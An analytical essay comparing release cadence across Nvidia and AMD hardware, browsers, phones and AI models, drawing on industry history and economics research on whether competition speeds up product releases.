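Nvidia's first chip nearly ruined the company. In Sequoia Capital's *Nvidia* (2023), a podcast from one of Nvidia's first investors, co-founder Jensen Huang recalled sending 250,000 chips to a card maker and getting 249,000 back. Nvidia abandoned its second chip, which didn't work with DirectX, the Microsoft interface that PC games were adopting. It then had enough money for only one attempt at the third, the RIVA 128.

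Chip companies normally needed several attempts to make a working chip. They sent a finished design to the factory (the "tape-out"), wrote software for the chips that came back, corrected the faults they found and sent the design again. Huang said that getting from tape-out to production often took a year or 18 months. Nvidia instead bought an emulator, a refrigerator-sized machine that imitates a chip before it is made, and tested its software on that first. Huang told Acquired, another podcast, that the emulator may have needed an hour to draw a single frame. But the chip worked on the first attempt, and Nvidia finished it in about six to eight months.

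The RIVA 128 sold a million units in its first four months. It supported 8 of the 32 kinds of colour blending in DirectX, so Nvidia had to persuade game developers to use only those 8.

Huang's account is first-hand, but he gave it decades later and some details vary. He put the number of competitors at about 30 in one interview, 50 in another and over 200 in Stanford eCorner's *Favoring Moore's Law Over Customer Feedback* (2009), though he may have had different years in mind.

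### A new chip each spring and autumn

Emulation shortened the lead time, and Nvidia shortened the interval between releases further by working on several chips at once. In *Nvidia's rise to the top*, Tae Kim, who wrote a history of the company, told Hickey that Nvidia cut the usual 18-month product cycle to six months. Shortform's *PDF Summary* of Kim's book describes an approach called "Three Teams, Two Seasons", with three chip designs in progress at once. Overlapping the work let each chip take three times as long as the interval between releases, as in Firefox's 2011 schedule.

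The two seasons were spring and autumn, when PC makers brought out new models. Nvidia's company timeline lists a clean sweep of the major PC makers' Pentium III models for spring 1999. Here are its main new chips by the season when cards reached the shops:

| On sale | Chip | Announced | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1997 | RIVA 128 | April 1997 | New design |
| Spring 1998 | RIVA 128ZX | February 1998 | Refresh |
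| Autumn 1998 | RIVA TNT | March 1998 | New design |
| Spring 1999 | RIVA TNT2 | March 1999 | Refresh |
| Autumn 1999 | GeForce 256 | August 1999 | New design |
| Spring 2000 | GeForce2 GTS | April 2000 | Refresh |
| Autumn 2000 | GeForce2 Ultra | August 2000 | Refresh |
| Spring 2001 | GeForce3 | February 2001 | New design |
| Autumn 2001 | GeForce3 Ti | October 2001 | Refresh |
| Spring 2002 | GeForce4 Ti | February 2002 | Refresh |

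Nvidia had a new chip to sell for ten seasons in a row, which fits the claim of a release every six months well. But only four of the ten chips were new designs, and those came about 12, 12 and 18 months apart. Even at its fastest, Nvidia released a new design about once a year and filled the gaps with refreshes of existing ones.

Announcement dates were much less regular than sale dates. Nvidia announced the TNT a month after the 128ZX, long before it could sell one. Its timeline lists the TNT2 in May 1999 and the GeForce 256 in August, but GeForce 256 cards didn't reach shops until October.

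### The fall of 3dfx

Former engineers from the workstation maker Silicon Graphics founded 3dfx in 1994, according to Tedium (2018). Its Voodoo cards, first sold to PC owners in 1996, were the ones serious players wanted. The company released Voodoo2 in early 1998, Voodoo3 in spring 1999 and Voodoo5 in summer 2000, so its main chips came more than a year apart. Between Voodoo3 and Voodoo5, Nvidia released the GeForce 256 and the GeForce2 GTS.

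By early 2000, 3dfx was behind Nvidia in technology and sales. Microprocessor Report's *PC 3D Prepares for PlayStation* (2000) explained that 3dfx's Voodoo3 could draw one pixel per clock cycle, while Nvidia's GeForce 256 had four pipelines working in parallel. Nvidia sold 16.6 million 3D chips in 1999, and 3dfx sold 3.3 million. In December 2000, 3dfx agreed to sell most of its assets to Nvidia, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

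Slow releases are only part of the explanation. In 1999, 3dfx also bought STB, a graphics card maker, and began selling its own cards. This gave the other card makers, which had been 3dfx's customers, a good reason to buy from Nvidia instead.

ATI survived without matching Nvidia's pace. It sold more 3D chips than any other company in 1999 (21.9 million), and then released a new main Radeon chip about once a year until 2002. AMD bought ATI in 2006 and was still selling Radeon cards in 2009, when Huang said that Nvidia was the only company left from the early contest. His claim was true only of independent graphics companies.

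### Why two years became normal

Nvidia missed its autumn release in 2002. It announced the GeForce FX that November, but the first cards didn't go on sale until early 2003. The FX combined a new design with a manufacturing process that was new to Nvidia, and Intel later adopted its tick-tock schedule to avoid that combination. ATI's Radeon 9700 had been on sale since August 2002 and was faster than anything Nvidia could offer.

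The interval between designs eventually grew to about two years. Nvidia's recent generations of gaming cards went on sale 24 to 28 months apart, in May 2016, September 2018, September 2020, October 2022 and January 2025.

Two changes probably contributed. The chips became far more complicated, going from around 20 million transistors in the GeForce 256 to 80 billion in the H100, a 2022 data-centre chip. Nvidia also went from dozens of rivals to one serious rival in gaming cards. Both changes happened over the same years, so we can't tell from release dates which mattered more.

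Data-centre GPUs were less regular at first. Nvidia introduced its Pascal architecture in April 2016, Volta only 13 months later, and Ampere three years after that. A two-year pattern began with Ampere:

| Product | Kind | Launch event | First large shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | Generation | May 2020 | Mid-2020 |
| Hopper | Generation | March 2022 | October 2022 |
| Blackwell | Generation | March 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 |
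| Blackwell Ultra | Refresh | March 2025 | Summer 2025 |
| Rubin | Generation | January 2026 | August to October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | Refresh | – | 2027 (planned) |
| Feynman | Generation | – | 2028 (planned) |

### What the "one-year rhythm" changed

Huang announced a "one-year rhythm" for data-centre products in June 2024, but The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) traces the first sign of the plan to a financial presentation in October 2023.

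Nvidia updates its products every year but introduces a new architecture only every other year. From Ampere to Rubin, new architectures launched 22, 24 and 22 months apart, and Feynman should follow Rubin by about two years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) also describes the plan as a new architecture every couple of years and an update to the range every year. When Nvidia (2026) launched Rubin, Huang spoke of delivering a new "generation" of AI supercomputers annually, which is accurate only if refreshes count as generations.

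Nvidia had also released refreshes before it promised a yearly rhythm. It put more memory on the Ampere chip in late 2020 and announced a version of Hopper with more memory in November 2023. The newer refreshes are larger and Nvidia announces them years ahead. The Next Platform gives the peak speed of each GPU package in petaflops (thousands of trillions of calculations per second), using low-precision 4-bit numbers:

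| Package | Petaflops | Gain over the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 10 | – |
| Blackwell Ultra | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Rubin | 50 | 3.3 times |
| Rubin Ultra (planned) | 100 | 2 times |

Rubin Ultra doubles the speed, a big step for a refresh, by putting four GPU chips in a package instead of two. Each chip is no faster than before, so customers mostly get more silicon per package.

Nvidia's central processors, which work alongside its GPUs, will go from a new design every four years to one every two when Rosa arrives in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. The site suggests that Nvidia probably added a design team, which would repeat the method it used in the 1990s.

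### From "full production" to full racks

A launch event can come most of a year before customers receive chips in large numbers. Nvidia presented Blackwell in March 2024, then found that too few of the manufactured chips worked. That August it told investors that it had changed the chip's mask, the template for printing the circuits, to raise the share that worked. In October Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that a design flaw was the cause and that it was entirely Nvidia's fault. Large shipments began around the end of the year.

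Blackwell's delay lengthened the gap before it and shortened the gap after it, which makes Nvidia's releases appear to speed up. Measured by first large shipments, Blackwell came about 26 months after Hopper, and Rubin came about 21 months after Blackwell. If Blackwell had shipped three months sooner, the gaps would have been about 23 and 24 months.

Rubin's progress in 2026 also depends on which milestone counts:

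- In January, Nvidia said that Rubin was in "full production", but also that its partners would have products only in the second half of the year.
- In July, Huang rejected reports that manufacturing problems could delay it, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*.
- In late August, Taiwanese server makers were still relying on older products while they waited for volume production, as Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, reported.
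- On 17 November, Nvidia announced that its main Rubin system, a rack of 72 GPUs, had shipped in the quarter to 25 October.

So at least seven months passed between "full production" and substantial sales. The phrase evidently refers to the start of a long process, in which the factory makes the chips and other companies then assemble and test the racks.

Rubin is now shipping in volume. It brought in $20 billion in that first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Rubin racks are running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). On 1 December, Nvidia's Ian Buck said the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*).

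Nvidia calls Rubin's ramp the fastest in its history, which is true in dollars. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first big quarter. But Nvidia was much smaller then, so Blackwell made up a larger share of its data-centre revenue, about 31% against 19% for Rubin. Nvidia also told investors in August 2025 that it was producing about 1,000 Blackwell racks a week, a rate Rubin has not yet reached.

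There is better evidence that customers could start using the new systems faster. The largest cloud companies took about a month to get Rubin into production, half as long as for Blackwell, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Rubin uses the same type of rack as Blackwell, which must have helped.

Rubin Ultra will be a harder test because Nvidia plans to put it in a new rack, Kyber, with 144 GPU packages. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that in July Huang didn't address rumours that Kyber would slip from 2027 to 2028. In November, Nvidia's roadmap still listed Rubin Ultra for 2027.

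### AMD's yearly plan

AMD announced its own yearly schedule for AI accelerators, the Instinct series, the day after Huang's "one-year rhythm" speech in June 2024:

| Product | Launch | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X | December 2023 | CDNA 3 |
| MI325X | October 2024 | CDNA 3, with more memory |
| MI350 series | June 2025 | CDNA 4 |
| MI400 series | 2026 (plan) | CDNA 5 |
| MI500 series | 2027 (plan) | CDNA 6 |

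AMD's plan looks more ambitious than Nvidia's because it calls for a new architecture every year from 2025. But architecture names are no better than version numbers as a measure of change. The last two rows are also only plans, and Blackwell and Rubin show how much delivery can differ from a plan.

AMD can't have drawn up its schedule in a day. AMD could have been responding to Nvidia's October 2023 plan, but the same customers were also asking both companies for more computing power.

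### Why customers keep older chips

AI companies don't replace their chips every year. Epoch AI measured how long each chip design was used to train frontier models, which it defined as those among the ten largest by computing power when they came out. For designs since Nvidia's V100 of 2017, the median time from the chip's release to the last such model was 3.9 years, long enough for Nvidia to introduce two new architectures, or four products on the yearly schedule.

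The sample is only five designs, with lifespans from 2.3 to 4.5 years, so the median could easily change as more designs drop out of use. Epoch AI excluded any design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since it might do so again. That is reasonable, but it leaves out chips that are still in use and may make the median too low. Epoch AI also measured each lifespan to a model's publication instead of the end of its training, which adds weeks or months.

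The seven older designs in the study had a median frontier lifespan of 2.6 years. These lifespans therefore seem to have got longer, though this is again based on very few cases.

A chip that no longer trains frontier models can also still be used to train smaller models or answer users' requests. Because its owner has already paid for it, replacing it makes sense only if the new chip's extra output is worth the price, or if the old chip is taking up power or space that the new one needs. The second reason could become more common, because many data centres are short of power and Nvidia says that Rubin produces ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as Blackwell for the same electricity.

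Yearly products still suit these customers because, like phone buyers, they buy at different times. They also have to arrange land, power, cooling and money years in advance, so The Next Platform thinks a public roadmap matters a great deal to them. A buyer who knows which chips will arrive in 2028 can design the building for them.

Growth matters even more than replacement. If a company doubles its stock of chips every year, half its chips will always be less than a year old, even if it never throws any away.

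### AI demand and the current pace

Demand for AI is the main reason Nvidia now updates its data-centre products every year. Data-centre products brought in 93% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026, and that revenue had risen 110% in a year. The timing also fits, since the yearly plan became public eleven months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Nvidia's gaming cards are a good comparison because they often share an architecture with its data-centre chips, and their releases didn't speed up. The 27 months between the last two gaming generations were slightly longer than the two gaps before. Nvidia's current data-centre pace is therefore partly a product of the AI boom, so it isn't an independent baseline for AI models.

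Kim gives more credit to Huang's habit of fast decisions and long hours. That may explain why Nvidia could keep up a hard schedule, but Huang also ran the company through the slow years. His resignation in November 2026 won't soon show how much he affected the pace, because engineers began work on the next few products long before he left.

Competition is also a weaker explanation this time. Nvidia was struggling against dozens of rivals when it sped up in the 1990s, but by 2023 it was already dominant. The Next Platform estimates that servers with Nvidia technology still made up 61% to 77% of all server revenue in 2025. AMD's accelerators and Google's and Amazon's in-house chips may have given Nvidia a reason not to slow down. But with its customers doubling their spending, Nvidia has plenty to gain from a new product every year, even without a close rival.

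## Does competition make companies release faster?

Competition affects when companies release new versions, but research doesn't show that more competition reliably shortens the time between releases. A company in a highly competitive market may do best by keeping to its own release schedule, and a monopolist that sells durable products still has reasons to keep improving them.

Part of the difficulty is that "faster" can mean several things, and studies of one often get cited as evidence about another:

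| Outcome | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent releases | The interval between versions in one series gets shorter | Microsoft Edge in 2026, with twice as many versions and about half as much in each |
| Faster technical progress | Products improve more per year | A yearly phone whose chip gains 30% each time instead of 15% |
| More variants | Companies sell more models at once | Samsung with 11 phones on sale in the United States while Apple had two |
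| A common date | Rivals launch together or adopt the same schedule | Graphics chips timed for the spring and autumn, when PC makers brought out new models |

### Keeping to a schedule in a fierce market

Brown and Eisenhardt compared six computer businesses, all in very competitive markets, and found that only the three successful ones replaced their products at regular intervals. These three were Midas, Cruising and Titan, a business software maker that started a new round of projects every 18 months. Businesses under similar competitive pressure therefore differed in how regular their schedules were. Since none of the six had an easy market, the comparison can't show whether weaker competition would have made the intervals longer.

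Brown and Eisenhardt thought a fixed interval helped mainly with the handover from one project to the next. At Midas, a few technical experts spent six months working out the next core product while the other engineers built small, advanced ones. Those engineers then moved to the core product. At the less successful businesses, people often had to find their next project themselves, which one manager compared to spending three months in the parking lot looking for a job. Some new projects had too few people and ran late, and sometimes managers invented work for people who had nothing to do.

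A regular schedule can also become synchronized with the market, so that new products arrive when customers are ready to buy. Brown and Eisenhardt called this "entrainment", a term from biology that describes, for example, how the body's rhythms follow day and night. They suggested that a company with a strong rhythm might even set the pace for its rivals.

Wanderer, one of the less successful businesses, shows how reacting to events can slow a company down. A senior executive there periodically imposed a new plan in response to surprises in the industry. The company started one project in December, stopped it in late March and restarted it in mid-May. By then, some of the team had moved to other work, and their replacements had to learn the job. Wanderer's products were typically late and behind the competition.

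The businesses' later results somewhat support the claim that the successful ones were better run. Titan's revenue growth rose from 30% to 50% after the study, and Cruising went from trailing its competitors to leading its market. NewWave, which had been growing quickly but had no regular schedule, fell short of expectations and its profitability halved. So the regular schedules weren't simply a result of companies already being strong.

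But the successful businesses also had clearer responsibilities, talked more within and between projects, and ran more cheap experiments to learn about future markets. With only six cases and several practices that went together, it's impossible to tell how much the fixed interval contributed. Brown and Eisenhardt studied nine businesses but left out the three middling ones to make the contrast clearer, which also makes the pattern look neater than it was. The case studies are a good source of hypotheses about schedules, but they don't measure the effect of competition on release intervals.

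### When companies respond to a rival's release

*Responding to rivals and complements* (Turner, Mitchell and Bettis, 2010) examined that effect more directly, using businesses that sold packaged software in the United States in the 1990s. It looked at how readily each business released a new generation after another company had released one. The paper defined a generation as a substantial technical advance in performance within the same broad technology. The other company could be a competitor or the maker of a complementary product, which customers use alongside the business's own, as they use a word processor with an operating system.

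As a few companies came to hold more of a market, businesses relied less on their own past release patterns and responded more to releases by competitors and makers of complementary products.

A company that times its releases against a rival's may have very few serious competitors, even though people often judge competition by the number of competitors. When two companies share a market, each has a lot to lose if the other releases first, whereas a new version from one of fifty small companies can't take many customers from any other.

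A company can also respond to a rival without releasing more often. Suppose it plans new versions for months 12, 24 and 36. A rival launches in month 20, so the company releases its second version early, in month 21. If it then releases the third in month 36 as planned, its last two intervals are 9 and 15 months instead of 12 and 12, but it has still released three versions in three years.

The result for complementary products suggests that not every cluster of launches is a race. If two word processors come out a month after a new operating system, both companies may have been waiting for it.

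An Emory University dissertation, *How Openness of Platform and Complementary Software Shapes Software Upgrade Strategy*, used a random sample of 300 software products. Upgrades became less frequent over a product's life, so the time between them can grow even if the competition stays the same. More open software tended to be upgraded more often. Developers of open-source programs, whose code anyone can use and change, also responded to new versions from commercial competitors by putting more work into their own programs, though extra work doesn't necessarily bring the next release forward.

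### How fast would Intel have improved without AMD?

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition makes products improve faster. Joseph Schumpeter proposed in 1942 that concentrated markets produce more innovation, and Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite in 1962. Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied this question for processors in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* They built a model of the processor market, fitted it to data from 1993 to 2004, and then removed AMD from the model to see how the market would change.

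The model works like this:

1. Each quarter, Intel and AMD each sell one processor. Each company chooses its price and how much to spend on research.
2. Research spending buys a chance of success. A success raises the speed of the company's processor by one step, or about 20%, and a failure leaves it unchanged.
3. Buyers compare the new processors with the one they already own. They can buy now or wait for something better or cheaper.
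4. Their purchases change which processors people own, and so how many will want a new one next quarter. Both companies take this into account when they set prices.

If a company spends $x$ and its research efficiency is $a$, its chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{ax}{1+ax}$$

When $ax$ is 1, the chance is 50%. Doubling the spending raises it only to 67%, so each extra dollar helps less than the last. A company that is behind has a higher $a$, because it can learn from the leader.

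Goettler and Gordon chose values for buyers' tastes and the companies' research efficiency that made the simulated market resemble the real one in prices, market shares and rate of improvement. They then simulated several versions of the market 10,000 times each. The table gives the chance that the best processor improves by a step in a given quarter, and converts it into the average time per step:

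| Market | Chance of a step each quarter | Average time per step | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% | 5.0 months | $194 |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | 4.8 months | $297 |
| Two equally strong Intels | 50.1% | 6.0 months | $147 |
| A planner maximising the total benefit to buyers and companies | 86.9% | 3.5 months | $44 |

Without AMD, Intel would have improved its processors 4.2% faster than the industry did with AMD in it. This is because processors last a long time. Someone who already owns a working one will buy another only if it is much better, so a monopolist has to compete with the processors it has already sold. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases were replacements, and people upgraded their processors about every 3.3 years.

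Intel faced that pressure with or without AMD. Without AMD, it could also have charged about 50% more, so every improvement would have been worth more to it. In the simulation, Intel alone spent about twice as much on research as Intel and AMD together. The market with two equal Intels had the slowest progress of the four because strong price competition left each company with less to gain from an improvement.

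The 4.2% difference is small and would have brought each step forward by about six days. AMD had a much larger effect on prices. Without AMD, buyers would have been about $12 billion a year worse off, even with slightly faster processors. The study is therefore better evidence that AMD made little difference to the pace of progress than that it held Intel back.

Even the direction of the effect depends on the assumptions. Goettler and Gordon also simulated companies that set prices without considering how today's sales would reduce tomorrow's demand. In that version, progress was slightly faster with AMD than without it (44.7% against 43.8%). The real companies presumably did consider future demand, but the reversal shows how much the result depends on products being durable and companies taking that into account when they set prices.

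The model also can't be used to study when a company would choose to release an improvement, because in it each one goes on sale as soon as the research succeeds. Real processor releases were much less closely tied to progress. Intel and AMD launched new products nearly every quarter, but in more than a fifth of quarters their fastest processors didn't get faster. Over the 12 years, Intel used 20 chip designs and AMD used 10, and they sold each design at about eight speeds on average. Counting products would therefore greatly overstate the number of technical advances.

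### Why close rivals may improve faster

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, argued that competition pushes a company to innovate if it is level with its rivals and discourages it if it is behind. Some invented profits for a market with two companies show why:

| | Level companies avoid competing | Level companies compete hard |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit | 10 | 10 |
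| Each company's profit when level | 5 | 1 |
| Profit of a company that is behind | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from pulling ahead | 5 | 9 |
| Gain from catching up | 5 | 1 |

Intense competition reduces the profits of companies that are level with their rivals, so those companies try harder to get ahead. It also means that a company that is behind has little to gain from catching up, because its profits would still be low once it drew level.

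The overall effect depends on how often companies are level. Where competition is weak, laggards tend to catch up and nobody is in a hurry to pull ahead, so companies are level most of the time and more competition speeds up innovation. Where competition is already fierce, one company is usually in front and the other has little reason to chase it, so more competition slows innovation. Innovation therefore follows an upside-down U, rising and then falling as competition increases.

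Aghion and colleagues compared these predictions with British companies' patents at the US patent office and found that they fitted well. The data also fitted the theory's prediction of a steeper curve in industries where companies are closer in technology. Griffith, a co-author of that study, and Van Reenen later reviewed the research that followed in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. However, patents measure progress only indirectly, and they don't measure release dates, since a company can patent an idea years before selling it or never sell it.

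These results conflict less with the Intel study than they seem to, partly because the researchers changed different things. Aghion and colleagues varied how hard two companies compete, while Goettler and Gordon removed one of the two companies. Also, in Aghion and colleagues' theory, a leader never innovates, because its profit depends only on being ahead. Intel had to keep improving even when it was ahead, or its customers would have kept their old processors. With durable products, more competition in Goettler and Gordon's model encouraged both level companies and laggards to innovate. When they changed the model so that products no longer lasted, more competition again encouraged level companies but discouraged laggards.

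Their other simulations suggest when a second company should speed up progress:

- **Many customers are buying for the first time.** A monopolist can sell to them without making its product much better than the last one, so it has less reason to innovate. Two companies still have to compete for them.
- **Buyers care a lot about quality and little about price.** Each company can then win many customers with a better product and still charge enough to pay for the research.
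- **Copying is possible but limited.** If laggards can catch up very easily, the leader gets little reward for its work. If they can't learn from the leader at all, they eventually give up. Progress peaked when copying was at 40% of its estimated strength, where two equal companies were 11.2% faster than a monopolist.

The smartphone market of the early 2010s met the first condition better than the PC market of 2004 did, because it had many first-time buyers. The Intel result also shouldn't be applied directly to a pay-per-use service, because its customers don't own an old version they can keep using for free.

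Goettler and Gordon also found an inverted U when they simulated shutting AMD out of part of the market. Progress was fastest when AMD could sell to only half the market, at 4.8% above the estimated rate for Intel and AMD.

### More models and common launch dates

Competition is more clearly linked to the number of products on sale. In Fan and Yang's simulations of the US smartphone market, mergers reduced the number of models available. Giarratana and Fosfuri (2007), in *Product Strategies and Survival in Schumpeterian Environments*, studied 270 companies that entered the US security software business between 1989 and 1998. The survivors had released versions of their products and broadened their range more aggressively. Variety may have helped them survive, but healthier companies could also afford to develop more products.

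A wider range shortens the pooled interval, but each series may keep its old one, as the iPhone and Galaxy S did.

Shared release dates are harder to interpret. Browser makers' matching schedules look like imitation, but companies can also arrive at similar schedules without watching each other if they depend on the same suppliers or sell in the same seasons. Following a shared calendar can even slow releases down. A phone maker that finishes a phone in June but waits until September to match the market's calendar delays its release by three months.

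### What ordinary competition looks like

The research suggests that a company in a competitive market often has its own release schedule but sometimes departs from it, especially when it has only a few large rivals. Its launches may cluster with theirs for reasons unrelated to racing to release first. The usual time between releases depends on the product and can be a year or two even where competition is intense.

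At the other extreme, PC models lasted only about three months by 1999, according to *Beating the Clock*, a study of how companies responded to rapid change in the PC industry. Competition was part of the reason, but so was the falling price of parts. Michael Dell, founder of the PC maker Dell, said that the cost of materials was dropping by 50% a year in 1998. At that rate, a part loses about 16% of its value in three months, so a company holding a large stock of parts has good reason to sell quickly and move on to the next model. Some of the pressure came from competition further up the supply chain, where makers of Pentium-compatible processors forced Intel to cut its prices faster. A count of PC models can't separate the effect of falling part prices from the effect of competition between PC makers.

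A better test compares a company's releases with its own usual schedule. If the company often launches early after a rival's release, and its later versions come early too, competition is probably speeding it up. If the next interval is longer to make up for the early launch, competition has only changed the date of one release. Another useful check is whether the interval changes when a strong rival enters or leaves the market while costs and technology stay much the same. By this standard, Intel's early launch of its 1 GHz chip in 2000 is stronger evidence of a race than the three-month life of a PC.

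## Is AI's release pace unusual by these baselines?

Anthropic and OpenAI update their main models about every two months, which is slower than browser makers but faster than phone and chip makers, so AI's pace is not unusual by this count. AI stands out more because new generations of models arrive in roughly half the time that new chip designs take, and because yearly progress on one broad measure has more than doubled since reasoning models appeared in 2024.

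### The three layers side by side

Each cell gives one company's typical interval. The refresh row shows the time between successive products in a series, whether or not the later one is a new generation.

| | Browser | Phone | Processor | Graphics chip | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Chrome: a week or less | iPhone software: 3 to 4 weeks | Intel: irregular | Nvidia driver software: about a month | No regular public record |
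| Refresh | Chrome: 2 weeks | iPhone: 1 year | Intel: 1 year | Nvidia: 1 year | Claude Opus: 2 months |
| Generation | Edge: no regular interval | iPhone: 2 to 3 years | AMD: just under 2 years | Nvidia: about 2 years | OpenAI: 9 to 14 months |

AI has no proper entry in the patch row. AI companies adjust a model's instructions and safety filters between releases, but they publish no schedule for these changes. A browser developer can often fix a few lines of code and leave the rest alone, whereas a small change to an AI model can unpredictably alter how it works elsewhere, as CNN noted in June 2025.

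The pace of AI refreshes is well within the range of these baselines. A new version of Opus came out every 57 days on average between February and September 2026, about four times Chrome's interval and a sixth of the iPhone's. AI companies run most of their models on their own servers, so a new version doesn't need a factory, a shop or even a download. Software is therefore a closer comparison than hardware, and two months between versions is unremarkable for software. Chrome has released new versions more often than that since 2010.

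AI's pace is outside today's range for generations. OpenAI's interval is about nine to 14 months, depending on whether GPT-6 Astra is a new base model. If it isn't, the latest interval is the 420 days (14 months) between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. If it is, it came 133 days after GPT-5.5, and the two intervals average about nine months. Both figures are far below the two years that AMD and Nvidia take, but they rest on one or two intervals at a single company.

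Browsers have no counterpart here, because their makers improve an engine for decades and hardly ever replace it.

Outsiders can get some idea of how much a new model differs from the last one without knowing how the company trained it. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They then trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals, setting each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites from each of 18 of the 20 newer versions, but only 27% of those from GPT-5 and 4% of those from Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

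So most new versions write much like their predecessors, as one would expect of refreshes. But the two breaks don't consistently coincide with new designs. Detection hardly got worse when Meta gave Llama 4 a new architecture, while GPT-5 was probably a refresh, if The Next Web is right about OpenAI's base models. Writing style is also a narrow measure, since a model can get much better at mathematics without changing its vocabulary.

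### How much has the pace changed?

Google took sixteen years to go from a new Chrome every six weeks to one every two. AI companies have only a few years of releases to look at, so the fairest comparison is the average speed-up per year. If a company's interval goes from $I_{\text{old}}$ to $I_{\text{new}}$ over $n$ years, that is

$$r = \left(\frac{I_{\text{old}}}{I_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/n} - 1$$

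| Series | Old interval | New interval | Speed-up | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, from 2010 | 42 days | 14 days | 3 times | 16 | 7% |
| Firefox, from before 2011 | 13 months | 14 days | 28 times | 15.5 | 24% |
| OpenAI's main model, from 2023 | 106 days | 65 days | 1.6 times | 2.5 | 22% |
| Anthropic's flagships, from 2024 | 116 days | 57 days | 2 times | 2 | 43% |
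| iPhone, from 2007 | 1 year | 1 year | None | 19 | 0% |

Both AI companies sped up faster than Chrome, but OpenAI sped up at about the same rate as Firefox. Firefox looks so different from Chrome only because its row starts before the switch to six-week releases. AI's acceleration therefore looks exceptional if the browser record starts in 2010, but normal if it starts a little earlier.

The yearly averages also hide some sudden changes. Mozilla cut the time between releases from 13 months to six weeks within a single year, a ninefold speed-up. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has come close to that with its main series.

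I wouldn't extend the 43% into the future. At that rate Opus would reach Chrome's two-week interval in about four years, but the gaps between Opus releases stopped shrinking in spring 2026. The investor Tunguz (2026) also found no upward trend in the leading labs' combined monthly releases since November 2025.

### How much does each release improve?

We need to measure how much each model improved to tell whether AI companies release more often by putting less into each version, as Microsoft does with Edge.

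The best available measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI introduced it in October 2025 because the best models were nearing full marks on one benchmark after another, so no single benchmark could compare them for long. The index combines each model's results on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

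A related index that Epoch AI built for mathematics shows how such a scale works. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$, and estimates the chance of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When $a$ is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. Points on a scale like this can't be turned into percentages, so GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't mean it is 15% better than a model that scores 130.

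Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024 and estimated the rates at about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, so the speed-up is more certain than its exact size or date. By November 2026 the top score had reached 174, according to Globaia. That is about six points above the trend line and close to the top of the range Epoch AI considered likely.

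If a company releases a model every two months and keeps up with the trend, each release gains 14 ÷ 6, or about 2.3 points. OpenAI's record fits that well. From GPT-5 to the strongest version of GPT-5.6, five releases added 11.1 points, or 2.2 each. Anthropic's Opus series was less even:

| Model | Days since previous | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | – | 144.4 | – |
| Opus 4.5 | 111 | 150.0 | 5.5 |
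| Opus 4.6 | 73 | 155.0 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 70 | 155.9 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 42 | 157.7 | 1.8 |
| Opus 5 | 57 | 161.6 | 3.9 |

The first two Opus gains averaged 5.3 points over gaps of about three months, and the next three averaged 2.2 points over gaps of about eight weeks. The yearly rate of gain fell from about 21 points to about 14. But each score is uncertain by around two points either way, which is as much as many releases gained, so the table is weak evidence that Anthropic's progress slowed, though it is good evidence that its releases got smaller as they became more frequent.

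Over a longer period, releases have become more frequent and more substantial. OpenAI updated GPT-4 several times in 2023 without raising its score, which was 126 in March, 122 in June and 126 for the first GPT-4 Turbo. The numbered releases of 2025 and 2026 seem to have been bigger steps than those unnumbered updates, at least on benchmarks.

Another way to define a generation is by its gain on the index. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4, a gain that took OpenAI almost two years. At 14 points a year, the same gain takes less than ten months.

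Chip gains are measured in different units. AMD says that each new Zen design from Zen 2 to Zen 5 did 13% to 19% more work per clock cycle, which has no direct equivalent in index points, so we can't tell whether a 14-point gain is larger or smaller. We can, however, compare how much of the progress comes from refreshes. On a log scale, the refresh between Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin contributed about a quarter of the fivefold gain in speed (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 5 = 0.25), and the new architecture contributed the rest.

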